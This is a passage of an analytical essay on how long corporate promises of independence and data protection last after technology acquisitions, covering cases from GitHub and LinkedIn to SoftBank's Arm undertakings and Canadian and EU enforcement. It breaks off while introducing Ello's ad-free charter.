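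In January 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, created a division called CoreAI to build the company's AI platform and developer tools, including GitHub. He wrote that Microsoft's internal boundaries were "meaningless" to customers and competitors. On August 11, GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, told staff in a memo published by GitHub that he was leaving to found a company and that GitHub would continue "as part of Microsoft's CoreAI organization". According to TechRadar's *GitHub CEO resigns*, Microsoft would not appoint a successor, and GitHub's leaders would report to CoreAI.

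The August announcement is the clearest date for the end of GitHub's independence, 7 years and 2 months after Microsoft promised it. January 2025 is also defensible, but GitHub still had its own chief executive then. PPC Land's *GitHub loses independence as Microsoft absorbs developer platform into CoreAI*, which is sharply critical of the change, also says the pledge lasted seven years. However, it describes the pledge as a promise that GitHub would "remain an independent company", which is more than Microsoft promised in 2018. People can remember a promise as stronger than it was after a company breaks it, so the original wording is worth checking.

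Microsoft has kept its promise of openness better than its promise of independence. Runtime, which regards GitHub's independence as over, credits Microsoft with a real change in attitude to open source. Dohmke pointed out in his memo that Copilot offered AI models from Anthropic and Google as well as from OpenAI, Microsoft's partner. GitHub also grew from 28 million developers at the sale to more than 150 million by August 2025.

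GitHub has since moved further into Microsoft. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that Daigle now also leads developer marketing across Microsoft, and that he said in October 2026 that GitHub was about 60% of the way through moving to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The move doesn't break the promise about clouds, which concerned where developers could run their own code. Demand for GitHub had grown so fast by June that Microsoft had to turn to its competitor Amazon for extra computing capacity, according to *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity* (Hale, 2026), though using Amazon's machines doesn't make GitHub independent.

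Microsoft has not said that it broke a promise. Nadella came closest to defending the company with his remark about boundaries, which implied that customers care about the product and not about how the company is organised. But Microsoft stressed GitHub's independence when it announced the acquisition in 2018 because customers did care about it. Microsoft repeated the promise on a call with investors that day, introducing it with the words "most importantly".

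### Red Hat and LinkedIn

IBM's promise of independence to Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, is now more than eight years old. When IBM announced the $34 billion purchase in October 2018, Red Hat said in the announcement that it would join IBM as "a distinct unit", with the "independence and neutrality" of its open-source work preserved. The promise also covered Red Hat's products and how it sold them. Neutrality mattered because Red Hat's software runs on the clouds of IBM's competitors.

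IBM became more specific about Red Hat's independence when the sale closed in July 2019. Arvind Krishna, then a senior vice president at IBM, said that Red Hat's product teams would make their own decisions about product plans, according to ITPro's *IBM doubles down on Red Hat independence*. Red Hat published an email in which its chief executive, Jim Whitehurst, told employees that IBM was committed to preserving the company's "independence, neutrality, culture and industry partnerships".

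From 2026, most of Red Hat's staff in human resources, finance, legal affairs and accounting move to IBM, according to Slashdot's *Red Hat Back-Office Team Moving To IBM From 2026*, which quotes The Register. Engineering, product, sales and marketing stay with Red Hat, "at least for now". These are the functions the 2018 promise described, so it still counts as kept. But Whitehurst's version also included Red Hat's culture, and an employee who now works for IBM could reasonably disagree that it was kept.

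Red Hat's users also objected when the company announced in December 2020 that it would end CentOS Linux, a free equivalent of its main product, and when it restricted public access to that product's source code in 2023. Many people blamed IBM, while Red Hat's managers defended the decisions as their own. If they were, the promise of independence held but didn't protect users from losing something they valued.

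Microsoft's promise of independence to LinkedIn, the professional network, is the oldest of those that have lasted. Microsoft agreed in June 2016 to buy the company for $26.2 billion and said LinkedIn would keep its "distinct brand, culture and independence", with Jeff Weiner remaining chief executive. The European Commission approved the sale on conditions, but these mainly protected competing networks' access to Microsoft's software and did not cover LinkedIn's independence.

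More than ten years later, LinkedIn still has its own name and its own chief executive, Dan Shapero. It also abandoned a plan to move onto Azure, a move GitHub is now making. But the managements of LinkedIn and Microsoft have grown closer. *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership* (Millward, 2026) reports the departure of Roslansky, who had spent 17 years at LinkedIn, six of them as its chief executive, and had come to oversee Microsoft's Office and Teams as well as LinkedIn. Microsoft doesn't seem to have absorbed LinkedIn, since it put a LinkedIn executive in charge of Office, and LinkedIn's leadership stayed in place when he announced his exit in October 2026. A strict researcher might still see his combined role as the end of LinkedIn's independence.

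### Shorter cases and the full table

Yahoo's promise to Tumblr failed fastest. When Yahoo bought the blogging site for $1.1 billion in May 2013, Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, promised "not to screw it up" and said that Tumblr would run as a separate business under its founder, David Karp. In early 2015 Yahoo merged Tumblr's advertising sales team with its own. It later separated the teams again, but Tumblr had already lost staff. In 2019 Verizon, which had bought Yahoo, sold Tumblr, reportedly for less than $3 million.

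Google's purchase of Nest, a thermostat maker, for $3.2 billion in January 2014 came with promises about management and data. Nest was to keep its own brand under its founder, Tony Fadell, and it told customers that its privacy policy limited use of their information to providing and improving Nest's products. Fadell left in 2016, and Google folded Nest into its hardware division in February 2018. In May 2019 Google announced that it would move Nest's customers to Google accounts, under Google's much broader privacy policy. Existing customers could keep their old accounts, but new customers had to use Google accounts. Google also promised to keep camera footage and sensor readings separate from advertising, a narrower promise than Nest's original one.

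Google agreed to buy DoubleClick for $3.1 billion in April 2007. According to EFF, Google promised not to merge DoubleClick's advertising data with its own user profiles. US and European authorities approved the purchase without conditions. The promise lasted about nine years, until Google changed its privacy policy in June 2016 to allow the combination, which it switched on by default for new accounts.

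When Google bought YouTube for $1.65 billion in October 2006, it said the video site would operate independently to preserve its brand and community. YouTube has kept its name and still has its own chief executive. But in November 2013 Google began requiring commenters on YouTube to have an account on Google+, its struggling social network. Like Facebook's rule for Oculus, this helped another of the owner's products while hurting the community, and Google dropped it within two years. A lenient researcher could treat the episode as a lapse and count the promise as kept.

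In June 2016, a group led by the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to buy most of Supercell, the Finnish studio behind the game *Clash of Clans*, for $8.6 billion. The group promised that Supercell would stay in Finland under its own management. Co-founder Ilkka Paananen was still running it from Helsinki in early 2025.

| Company and buyer | Announced | Promise, and who made it | First clear departure | Time elapsed | Outcome |
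|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, Google | October 2006 | Operate independently (Google) | Google+ accounts required for comments, November 2013 | 7 years 1 month | Broken, later reversed |
| DoubleClick, Google | April 2007 | Keep advertising data apart from user profiles (Google) | New privacy policy, June 2016 | 9 years 2 months | Broken |
| Instagram, Facebook | April 2012 | Build and grow independently (Zuckerberg) | Facebook's interventions of 2018, dated by the founders' exit that September | 6 years 5 months | Broken |
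| Tumblr, Yahoo | May 2013 | Run as a separate business (Yahoo) | Sales teams merged, early 2015 | Under 2 years | Broken |
| Nest, Google | January 2014 | Use customer data only for Nest's products (Nest) | Move to Google accounts, May 2019 | 5 years 4 months | Broken |
| Oculus, Facebook | March 2014 | Operate independently (Zuckerberg); no Facebook login at every use (Luckey) | Facebook accounts required, August 2020 | 6 years 5 months | Broken, later reversed |
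| LinkedIn, Microsoft | June 2016 | Keep brand, culture and independence (Microsoft) | None clear | Over 10 years so far | Kept |
| Supercell, Tencent | June 2016 | Stay in Finland under its own management (Tencent) | None known by early 2025 | Over 8 years | Kept |
| GitHub, Microsoft | June 2018 | Operate independently (Microsoft) | Absorbed into CoreAI, August 2025 | 7 years 2 months | Broken |
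| Red Hat, IBM | October 2018 | Distinct unit with independent, neutral open-source work (IBM and Red Hat) | None clear | Over 8 years so far | Kept |

Seven of the ten promises failed, but only Tumblr's failed within five years. Each sale is at least eight years old, so every promise had more than five years in which to fail. The five-year figure depends on the date assigned to each failure. Counting Iribe's removal from the top of Oculus in 2016 and Nest's loss of its separate status in 2018 would raise it to three.

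The promises lasted at three companies, LinkedIn, Supercell and Red Hat. Each had revenue of more than $2 billion a year when it was sold, far more than any of the other seven. GitHub had about $200 million in 2017. A buyer has less reason to interfere with a business that already covers its own costs, and more to lose if the staff or customers leave. Ten cases are too few to establish that high revenue helps a promise last, particularly since the pattern was noticed only after the outcomes were known, but the idea would be easy to test on a larger set.

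### Which acquired firms buyers absorb

Management researchers avoid some of this selection bias by starting from large sets of deals, most of which never made the news, and recording what happened to each acquired firm.

*Acquisitions of small high-tech firms as a mechanism for external knowledge sourcing* covers 458 deals from 2001 to 2005. It classifies them by whether the buyer absorbed the firm or kept it as a separate unit, and whether it replaced or kept the chief executive. A separate firm that keeps its chief executive has the most autonomy, and an absorbed firm with a new one has the least. On this scale, LinkedIn began with the most autonomy. GitHub began with less, as a separate unit with a chief executive from Microsoft, and then lost its separate status.

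Buyers in the study tended to integrate a firm more closely if it made a component of a larger product or worked in a related market. This tendency was weaker if the two firms had similar technology or had worked together before the sale.

*Integrating Acquired Capabilities* (Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2009) found much the same pattern in 207 acquisitions by 49 buyers in the computer hardware industry. If a company that makes network equipment buys a firm that designs one of the chips inside it, for example, engineers may have to redesign other parts each time the chip changes, so each team needs to know what the other is doing. Putting the teams in one department gives them the same boss, procedures and goal, which makes it easier for each to predict what the other will do. The teams would have much less to coordinate if the company had bought a finished product that it could sell as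 it was.

Integration also has a drawback, which these researchers call the loss of autonomy. Engineers who joined a small firm because they could see their work affect its success may lose interest in a large department where they can't, and the best may leave. The buyer's procedures also replace working habits that helped the small firm invent things, so integration can damage what the buyer paid for. Puranam and Singh argue that the buyer will accept this damage when the two firms depend heavily on each other, because the gains from coordination grow with that dependence and the harm from lost autonomy does not directly depend on it.

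A buyer that wants a standalone product gives up little by promising it independence, but the promise can come under pressure if the buyer later wants to make the product part of something else. GitHub was largely a standalone business when Microsoft bought it in 2018. By 2025 Microsoft wanted it as one layer of an AI platform, alongside its cloud and its code editor, which weakened the case for a separate organisation. Facebook's login rule similarly tied the Oculus headset to its social network.

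### What integration does to the acquired firm

*The Process of Post-Merger Integration*, a research review by Graebner, Heimeriks and colleagues, reports that mergers have mixed effects on innovation, depending on what the buyer wanted. One study found that absorbing a firm delayed its first new product after the sale but had no significant effect on later ones. In another, absorption helped the buyer build on the acquired firm's existing knowledge, as shown by later patents that cited the firm's earlier ones. But it reduced the number of new patents on which inventors from both firms worked together. Two more studies found that acquired inventors produced fewer patents after absorption, and in one of these, the inventors harmed were those who had lost standing relative to their new colleagues.

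So a buyer that mainly wants an existing technology may gain from absorbing the firm, while one that wants the firm's future inventions has a reason to leave it alone. But in the studies that Graebner and colleagues reviewed, autonomy only sometimes went with better performance. One study found a benefit only when the buyer and the acquired firm were in unrelated businesses. Another found that autonomy helped retain staff, which helped the buyer learn the firm's technology, while a third found that autonomy reduced the useful transfer of knowledge.

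The review also questions whether integration and autonomy are opposites. In 2013, Zaheer, Castañer and Souder measured them separately, defining integration as how far the buyer brought the acquired firm's activities into its own chain of command, and autonomy as how far it deferred to the firm's managers on decisions about those activities. The correlation was only −0.19 and not statistically significant. A buyer can let the acquired managers keep making decisions after the organisations merge, and can overrule them even if the organisations stay separate.

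That distinction matters for judging promises, because "independent" could refer to either. Instagram kept its own app and founders for six years while depending on Facebook for staff, so it would have looked more independent on an organisation chart than Systrom's testimony suggests it was. Red Hat's accountants may move to IBM without IBM gaining any say over the software. Outsiders usually see the organisation chart first, and they may learn little from it about who makes decisions.

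### How often acquired staff leave

Employees of acquired firms often leave, even without a public quarrel like the ones at WhatsApp and Instagram. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US Census records to follow employees of high-tech start-ups less than ten years old through roughly 4,000 acquisitions between 1990 and 2011. Kim left out the founders because the theory was about people who don't help decide on the sale, and founders usually do.

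People leave jobs all the time, so to see whether the sale mattered, Kim matched each acquired worker with a similar person whom the same buyer had hired in the ordinary way in the same year. Kim then compared how many in each group had left after one, two and three years. About a third of the acquired workers left in the first year, compared with roughly one in eight of the ordinary hires.

Kim's explanation is that the acquired workers, unlike the ordinary hires, had not chosen to work for a large company and put up with its procedures. The results fit this explanation. The more the start-up differed from its buyer, the more acquired workers left, but such differences had no similar effect on ordinary hires. High earners, who can find other jobs more easily, were especially likely to leave. One early employee of a start-up bought in 2014 told Kim that the new owner's "internal processes,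 language, and rules took months to learn".

Buyers try to keep acquired staff from leaving. Kim notes that they typically offer these employees shares that vest over three or four years, often together with a ban on working for competitors. Buyers also seem to get better at retaining staff with practice, since companies that had bought several start-ups lost fewer people when an acquired firm was a poor match.

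These departures can weaken a promise before anyone breaks it. The employees who remember why the company made the promise, and who would object if the new owner changed course, did not choose to work for that owner. If many of them leave in the first year, and others once their shares have vested, fewer people will be left to resist. Kim did not study this, but it fits the table, where most promises outlasted the usual vesting period and failed a few years later.

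### Why these studies give no failure rate for promises

None of this research gives a base rate for broken pledges, because the studies record whether a buyer absorbed a firm and whether its people left, but not what anyone had promised them. A buyer that absorbs a start-up after announcing that it would has kept its word. Acquired staff can leave in large numbers even when the buyer keeps every promise, or all stay even when it merges databases that it had promised to keep apart.

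The samples also differ from the cases in the table. Most of the firms were small, the deals are now more than ten years old, and many of the buyers wanted a technology or a team rather than a service with millions of users. Users of a large service can protest or leave if the owner changes it, but the buyer of a small chip designer does not face that pressure. The effects of integration are also uncertain, because buyers choose which firms to absorb. If they absorb firms that are already struggling, those firms would have invented less anyway.

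A researcher could close much of this gap by taking a complete list of deals, such as the 458 from 2001 to 2005, and finding the announcement of each one. They could then compare how often buyers absorbed the company after promising independence and after saying nothing, which would show whether a promise makes any difference to what a buyer does. Even a complete list of promises cannot show that, because some of the buyers who kept their word would have left the company alone anyway.

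## Do acquisition promises last longer when an authority can enforce them?

The promises that Google, Facebook and Microsoft made about the companies they bought were mostly voluntary. Users and staff could complain when a buyer broke one, and sometimes the buyer backed down, but nobody could make it comply. The FTC's letter about WhatsApp went a little further than a complaint, but no lawsuit followed. Britain, Canada and the European Union have tried promises that an authority can enforce.

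### Kraft, Cadbury and Britain's two kinds of promise

In October 2007 the British chocolate maker Cadbury announced that it would close its Somerdale factory in stages. It then began to invest more than £100 million in new plants, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Takeover Panel censures Kraft over Cadbury bid* (2010). Kraft, an American food company, later made a hostile bid for Cadbury and said publicly that it believed it could keep Somerdale open. A week after the offer closed, Kraft announced that the factory would shut after all, and about 400 jobs were lost. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Kraft said that Cadbury's plans had gone too far to reverse at a reasonable cost.

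The Takeover Panel, which writes and enforces the rules for bids for British public companies, censured Kraft in May 2010. It accepted that Kraft had honestly believed what it said, but criticised the company for saying it without knowing how advanced the closure was. Kraft paid no fine. Its general counsel told The Times that the company had "never made a promise or a commitment" to keep the factory. A parliamentary committee was harsher than the Panel, saying Kraft had left itself open to the charge of either incompetence or a "cynical ploy". The UK Government reprinted that passage in its reply to the committee.

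Kraft's lawyer had a point, since "we believe we can" is weaker than "we will". But people heard the statement while deciding whether to sell their shares or look for another job, and it gained Kraft some goodwill during a hostile bid. If the statement counts as an acquisition pledge, it failed faster than any of the technology companies' promises, including Yahoo's to Tumblr.

The Takeover Panel's consultation on changing the rules drew 97 formal responses, which its *Review of Certain Aspects of the Regulation of Takeover Bids* (2010) called unprecedented. The rules that followed required bidders to state their plans for the target's staff and sites. CMS Law-Now's *Takeover promises* (2014) explains that the Panel in effect treated each stated plan as a commitment for 12 months unless circumstances changed materially.

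A second controversy came in 2014, when the American drug company Pfizer tried to buy its British rival AstraZeneca. Pfizer wrote to the prime minister, David Cameron, promising among other things to base the combined company in Britain. It called its commitment to the country legally binding, but its chief executive then admitted to members of parliament that jobs would be lost, Fortune (2016) reported. Pfizer abandoned the bid, so its promises were never tested.

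Since January 2015 the Panel has distinguished two kinds of promise. One of them, the post-offer undertaking, is binding. The bidder must label it as an undertaking, say how long it lasts and state any conditions in advance. Thornton (2016), in *First scheme of arrangement including post-offer undertakings sanctioned by the court*, quotes the requirement that an undertaking be "specific and precise, readily understandable and capable of objective assessment". The Panel can appoint an independent supervisor to check on the company and can go to court if the company fails to comply.

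A post-offer intention statement only describes what the bidder plans to do. It must be accurate when made and rest on reasonable grounds, a test that Kraft failed. The bidder can still change its mind afterwards.

The 2015 reform therefore strengthened formal undertakings and probably weakened ordinary statements. Before it, the Panel held bidders to their ordinary statements for a year. Now a bidder that wants to be bound has to volunteer an undertaking. Giles Distin, a takeover lawyer whom Sinclair interviewed for the accountants' institute ICAEW, calls undertakings "very rare" and says they often involve companies that are particularly important to the British economy or their industry. The few bidders that volunteer are presumably confident of complying, so their record will tend to look better than other bidders' would under the same rules.

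### SoftBank's promise to double Arm's British staff

Arm, based in Cambridge, designs the processors used in most smartphones. In July 2016, weeks after Britain voted to leave the European Union, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank agreed to buy Arm for about £24 billion. The new prime minister, Theresa May, spoke to SoftBank's chief executive, and Oxford Law Blogs (2016) argues that the political circumstances pushed SoftBank towards binding commitments.

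SoftBank undertook to double Arm's British workforce within five years, increase its staff elsewhere, maintain its share of technical employees and keep its headquarters in Cambridge. It attached no conditions to these undertakings (Conventus Law, 2016), which were apparently the first that any bidder had given under the new rules. SoftBank's announcement also said the deal would leave Arm's "business model, culture and brand unchanged" (Arm, 2016), which would have been much harder to turn into an undertaking.

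When the sale closed on September 5, 2016, the companies published a starting count of 1,749 British employees, which made the target at least 3,498 by autumn 2021. City A.M.'s *SoftBank confirms creation of 1,700 UK jobs* reported that the accountancy firm Grant Thornton would supervise compliance and that 76.7% of Arm's staff worldwide were technical. The condition on technical staff stopped SoftBank from meeting the target with cheap, low-skilled jobs, a risk that City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won “national interest” backing from Theresa May* pointed out.

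The wording still allowed some flexibility. The judge who approved the takeover noted that Arm only had to keep a presence in Cambridge that it "designated" as its global headquarters, according to Thornton, who represented Arm. It did not have to hold board meetings there. The headcount in the first annual report included some employees whom SoftBank had transferred to Arm, which the rules allowed, according to ITPro's *ARM hires 1,000 staff after SoftBank buy-out*.

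| Date | Arm's British staff |
|---|---|
| September 2016, the starting count | 1,749 |
| 2017, first annual report | 2,173 |
| About a year before the deadline | 3,004 |
| 2021, the deadline year | More than 3,500 |
| Autumn 2022 | About 2,800 |

With a year to go, Arm was still about 490 people short. It had added 262 in the previous 12 months, so it needed to hire almost twice as fast, during a pandemic and while SoftBank was trying to sell it to the American chip company Nvidia. Arm's chief executive, Simon Segars, said the company planned to hire a large number of graduates and that the Nvidia deal did not affect the pledge (Khalili, *Arm scrambling to meet pledge to double UK headcount*).

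UKTN's *Arm cuts 40% of UK jobs created by SoftBank’s 2016 pledge* (2022) reports that Arm met the target, and Tom's Hardware's *Arm’s UK Staff Cut ‘By up to 20%'* also says that SoftBank kept its pledge. These press accounts give round figures and do not quote the final report to the Panel. The rounding matters slightly because the target was so close to 3,500, but neither article expresses doubt about the result.

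In December 2021, three months after the undertakings lapsed, NVIDIA and Arm (2021) told Britain's competition authority that SoftBank's "investment phase" had ended. They wanted approval for their merger, so they had a reason to make Arm's prospects as a separate company look poor. The deal collapsed in February 2022, and in March Arm announced it would cut 12% to 15% of its staff worldwide.

By that autumn, Arm had lost about 700 of its 3,500 British employees, or 20%. The headline of City A.M.'s *Chip designer Arm’s workforce nearly halves despite SoftBank promise* exaggerates the loss, since the article itself puts the remaining British staff at 2,800. Several reports give a figure of 40%, which is the share of jobs created under the pledge that were later cut. Computing's *Layoffs at chip designer Arm hit UK hardest* gives both figures and reports that Arm also lost 550 jobs in other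 countries, which works out at about 16% of its staff there.

SoftBank's promise therefore expired and was not broken. Arm still had about 60% more British staff in 2022 than when SoftBank bought it. But the promise did not secure 3,500 permanent jobs, because the number of staff fell below that within about a year of the deadline.

It is hard to know how much of the hiring the undertaking caused, because SoftBank wanted Arm to grow and may have promised a number it already expected to reach. The rush to hire in the last year is better evidence that the undertaking mattered. An owner preparing to sell a company usually has little reason to speed up hiring in one particular country, but the deadline gave SoftBank a reason.

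### What a statement of intention is worth

Most British takeovers involve only statements of intention. When a bidder announces a firm offer, it must state its plans for the target's business, staff, sites, headquarters, research and pensions, even if it plans no changes. It must repeat these statements in the formal offer document.

If the bidder decides to act differently within 12 months of the end of the offer period, or within any other period it has named, it must consult the Panel. It must then announce what it has done and why, unless the Panel excuses it. HSF Kramer gives examples of bidders that changed their plans. Vermeg did so after it bought Lombard Risk Management in 2018 and found that the company was performing worse than expected. Others cut jobs or pay during the Covid-19 pandemic.

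At the end of the period, the bidder must also tell the Panel in writing whether it did what it said it would, and publish this confirmation. The Takeover Panel's *Statements of Intention and Related Matters* (2017) introduced the publication requirement from January 2018. Until then, bidders had confirmed privately to the Panel's staff. The Panel expected the published confirmations to be short, because a bidder that had changed its plans should already have announced it.

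These confirmations could provide a record that includes the promises nobody complained about, which is missing for technology companies' voluntary promises. There are few enough confirmations for a researcher to read them all. The Takeover Panel's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024) counts 61 firm offers in the year to March 2024 and 48 in the year before, although some never lead to a takeover. The bidders write the confirmations themselves, but the Panel keeps a schedule of their contents and checks it against press reports.

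A high rate of compliance in such a count might still mean little, because bidders can word their intentions so vaguely that they can hardly fail to carry them out. HSF Kramer quotes a common statement in which the bidder says it will safeguard employees' existing rights "in accordance with applicable law", which it would have to do anyway. In another, the bidder says it has not yet seen enough information to form a detailed strategy and will work one out with the target's managers after the sale. An employee could not learn from either statement whether their office will close.

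The Takeover Panel objected to this practice in *Panel Bulletin 7* (May 2024). Its staff rejected several excuses they had heard from bidders, including that a bidder unsure of its expected savings has no intentions to disclose, and that its only plan for the first year is a strategic review. They also rejected the arguments that wording is acceptable because another bidder used it, and that a bidder can leave out the details of job cuts it already has in mind. They wrote that a bidder "will almost always have developed specific intentions" and must state them.

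Distin told Sinclair that bidders use contingent wording to keep their options open after the deal without causing political trouble before it. Clearer statements might make some deals harder to complete, because the truth could alarm the target's staff. Rick Thompson, an investment banker, called the statements "a bit tick-box" and wondered about their value, but Helen Roxburgh of the accountancy firm KPMG tells clients to treat them as effectively binding while they last.

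The Panel cannot ask a court to enforce an intention statement, but it can censure a bidder that ignores the rules. Its most serious sanction is "cold-shouldering", a public declaration that someone is unlikely to follow the takeover rules. Regulated British firms must then refuse to act for that person in a takeover. Thompson considers the threat very effective because people who work on takeovers want to keep doing so. It probably deters a bank or a frequent buyer more than a foreign company that expects to make only one British acquisition. Cold-shouldering can also be slow. In 2024 the Panel finished cold-shouldering ten people connected with the property company MWB Group, in a case about secret shareholdings that dated from January 2010.

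### Canada's confidential undertakings

Canada has a longer history of binding promises. Under the Investment Canada Act, the government reviews large foreign takeovers and approves those it considers likely to be of net benefit to the country. To win approval, buyers usually offer undertakings on jobs, investment or production, which the government can ask a court to enforce.

U.S. Steel gave 31 undertakings when it bought the Canadian steelmaker Stelco in 2007. It promised to raise output by 10% and employ an average of 3,105 people at the Canadian plants over three years. Demand for steel collapsed in the financial crisis, and by the spring of 2009 U.S. Steel had idled most of the Canadian operations and laid off many of the workers.

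In July 2009 the government sued, the first time it had done so under the Act. It asked the Federal Court to order U.S. Steel to comply and to impose penalties of up to C$10,000 a day for each breach. U.S. Steel blamed the recession and argued that the penalties were unconstitutional, an argument the courts rejected. The two sides settled in December 2011, before any court ruled on whether the company had an adequate excuse. U.S. Steel paid no penalty, but promised to keep operating in Canada until 2015 and to invest a further C$50 million in its plants there.

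U.S. Steel therefore broke its output and employment promises within about 18 months, even though they were precise, short and legally binding. Canada would presumably not have obtained the new investment without the lawsuit. But the workers who lost their jobs in 2009 did not get what U.S. Steel had promised them, and the original three-year term had passed by the time of the settlement.

The Stelco promises are unusual mainly because the public knows what they were. The Act treats most of what investors tell the government as privileged, so outsiders seldom see the full list of undertakings or the company's reports on them. Researchers can't calculate a compliance rate because the public record doesn't show how many undertakings buyers gave or how many they carried out.

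Counting lawsuits instead could understate how often buyers break their undertakings. Suppose 100 buyers give undertakings and 30 fail to meet them. The government excuses 15 because of a recession, quietly renegotiates with 14 and sues one. The public sees one lawsuit and could conclude that 99% of buyers complied, when only 70% did. These numbers are invented, but the government does have this kind of discretion. Under its guidelines, it will not hold investors accountable for failures that clearly result from factors beyond their control. A minister who approved a takeover may also be reluctant to announce that it has gone badly.

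### Google's promise about Fitbit data

When Google announced in November 2019 that it would buy Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, for $2.1 billion, it said it would not use Fitbit users' health data for its advertising. This promise was hard to trust because Google had dropped its promise about DoubleClick's data in 2016 and had begun moving Nest's customers to Google accounts earlier in 2019.

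The European Commission approved Google's purchase of Fitbit in December 2020 on conditions. For users in the European Economic Area, Google had to store Fitbit health data separately from the data it used for advertising, and let users choose whether its other services could use their health data. It also had to keep giving other companies' apps free access to Fitbit data when the user agreed. The conditions last for ten years, and the Commission can extend the one on advertising for up to ten more. In the United States, Google's promise remained voluntary.

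The conditions are still in force and have more than four years to run. Since 2023, new Fitbit users have needed a Google account, as Nest's customers did before them, but this does not break the promise if the health data stay out of Google's advertising systems. An independent trustee monitors Google's compliance and reports to the Commission, not to the public, so for outsiders the outcome is closer to unknown than to kept. The Commission is much better placed to discover a breach than users were at DoubleClick or Nest, and it can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

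The European conditions have been in place for nearly six years, slightly longer than Nest's voluntary promise lasted but well short of the nine years that Google kept its promise about DoubleClick. Comparing European and American users in 2031 would be more informative. If Google started using Americans' health data for advertising but not Europeans', that would be strong evidence that enforcement matters.

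### Obeying the terms and achieving their purpose

The Fitbit conditions are behavioural remedies, meaning rules on how a merged company acts rather than a forced sale of part of the business. Economists have studied such remedies in many more mergers, but mostly to learn whether competition survived, not whether the company obeyed the rules.

In 2017 the FTC published *The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006-2012*, a review of conditions it had placed on past mergers. Its staff interviewed companies in the affected markets and examined sales data for 50 merger orders. Four of these involved vertical mergers, in which a company buys its supplier or its customer. For example, a drinks company that buys its rivals' bottler could learn the rivals' plans, so the FTC might require it to keep that information from its marketing staff. The FTC judged all four vertical remedies successful, meaning that competition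 stayed at its earlier level or soon returned to it.

Kwoka (2015) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, which combined published studies of prices after individual US mergers. Prices tended to rise after mergers that authorities had allowed subject to behavioural conditions, and they rose more than after mergers where authorities had required a sale of assets. Two FTC economists, Michael Vita and David Osinski, criticised the book for drawing broad conclusions from few mergers, a problem that is especially serious for its findings on behavioural conditions.

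Both findings can be right. Kwoka looked mainly at mergers between direct competitors, where the merged company has a lasting incentive to raise prices and the authority has to restrain it indefinitely. The risk in a vertical merger is often narrower, and a rule against passing on rivals' secrets may be enough. The FTC was also evaluating its own remedies, and four cases are too few to support a success rate. Even if behavioural remedies failed in a tenth of all vertical mergers, a sample of four would contain no failures about two thirds of the time.

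Neither study gives figures for how often companies keep their word. A company can follow every rule in a merger order while its customers pay more, because the authority chose the wrong rules. It can also break a reporting requirement without harming competition. Arm could have met its headquarters undertaking with little more than an office called its headquarters, even if its most important decisions had moved abroad. Promises therefore probably achieve their purpose less often than companies obey their terms.

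### Enforcement, precise wording or a short term

SoftBank's undertaking was enforceable, precise and limited to five years, so its success alone does not show which of these features mattered. The voluntary promises offer a partial comparison, since nine of the ten also lasted at least five years. They were easier to keep at first, because most required the buyer only to leave things as they were, while SoftBank had to hire more than 1,700 people. But if SoftBank had promised to maintain the doubled workforce indefinitely, it would have broken that promise about five and a half years after the purchase, slightly sooner than Facebook broke its promises about Instagram and Oculus.

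The short term therefore probably explains much of the better record. SoftBank fulfilled its promises, which expired before its plans for Arm changed, so the change didn't break them. A short term doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its promises, though. In the Stelco case, a recession made U.S. Steel's promises very expensive within their three-year term.

Palmer Luckey's guarantee about Facebook logins was among the most specific of the voluntary promises, but Facebook still dropped it. Precise wording helps more when an authority can enforce the promise, because a supervisor can check the number of employees more easily than respect for a company's culture. Precise wording also makes a breach harder to deny, which may be why bidders prefer vague statements when the rules allow them.

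Enforcement probably changed what SoftBank did in the final year, and it gave Canada a way to bargain after U.S. Steel failed to keep its promises. Canada sued while those promises were still in force, so it could win concessions even after their three-year term had passed. But Arm employees who lost their jobs in 2022 had no claim under SoftBank's undertaking, because SoftBank had already done everything the undertaking required.

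## What happened to promises technology companies made at their founding?

SoftBank gave its promises about Arm to a regulator that could take it to court. Founders rarely make their promises to anyone with that power, so those who want to be believed have to bind themselves. A few have written a promise into the company's charter or set up a nonprofit, which has no shares to sell. Software founders have often relied on an open-source licence, which lets anyone reuse the code. A company can release its next version on stricter terms, but people who have the old version may keep using it on the old terms.

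### Which well-known examples were promises

Some of the companies people mention most often when discussing founding pledges never made one. Netflix began in 1997 by renting out DVDs and promised nothing about advertising then. In July 2019 it told shareholders that speculation about a move into advertising was false, but it was only denying that it had such a plan at the time. It launched a cheaper subscription with ads in November 2022, and subscribers can still pay for a version without them.

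Craigslist, a local classifieds website that Craig Newmark started in 1995, has long carried no banner advertising. Many of its users admire this practice, but Newmark did not promise to continue it.

Wikipedia has carried no advertising in more than 25 years, probably more because of a volunteer revolt than because of anything its founders said at the start. In its first years it belonged to a web company called Bomis. In February 2002 Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger mentioned that Bomis might soon sell ads on it, and many of the volunteers writing in Spanish left and copied their articles to a site of their own. Wikipedia passed to a nonprofit foundation in 2003.

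Some time after its founding, Mozilla, the nonprofit-owned maker of the Firefox browser, promised on its website that it would never sell people's personal data. Asked whether Firefox did so, the site said "never have, never will". Mozilla removed those words in February 2025, more than 20 years after the Mozilla Foundation began. The promise counts as broken, although Mozilla denied selling data in the sense that most people understand and said it could no longer make a blanket claim because some laws define the sale of data so broadly.

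The messaging app Signal is a better example of a founding pledge. Brian Acton, who had left WhatsApp the year before, and the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike set up the nonprofit Signal Foundation in February 2018 with $50 million of Acton's money. They said it would build technology that did not depend on turning personal data into a commodity, and Signal says its app has no ads or trackers. Nearly nine years later, the foundation is not known to have broken that pledge.

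Elastic and Redis also made their promises about open-source licences late, in 2018, when both companies were at least six years old. This section includes them because each company promised to keep the terms under which a founder had first released the software and volunteers had contributed code. Both made these promises while restricting or rearranging other parts of their software, when programmers had begun to worry. WhatsApp's Jan Koum similarly wrote his reassurance about data a month after the sale to Facebook.

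### Ello's charter

Ello was a social network that opened on August 7, 2014, with 90 users and a manifesto that included the line "You are not a product." By late October it had more than a million users, according to The New York Times' *Ello Enshrines Ad-Free Status in Its Charter and Raises $5.5 Million* (2014).

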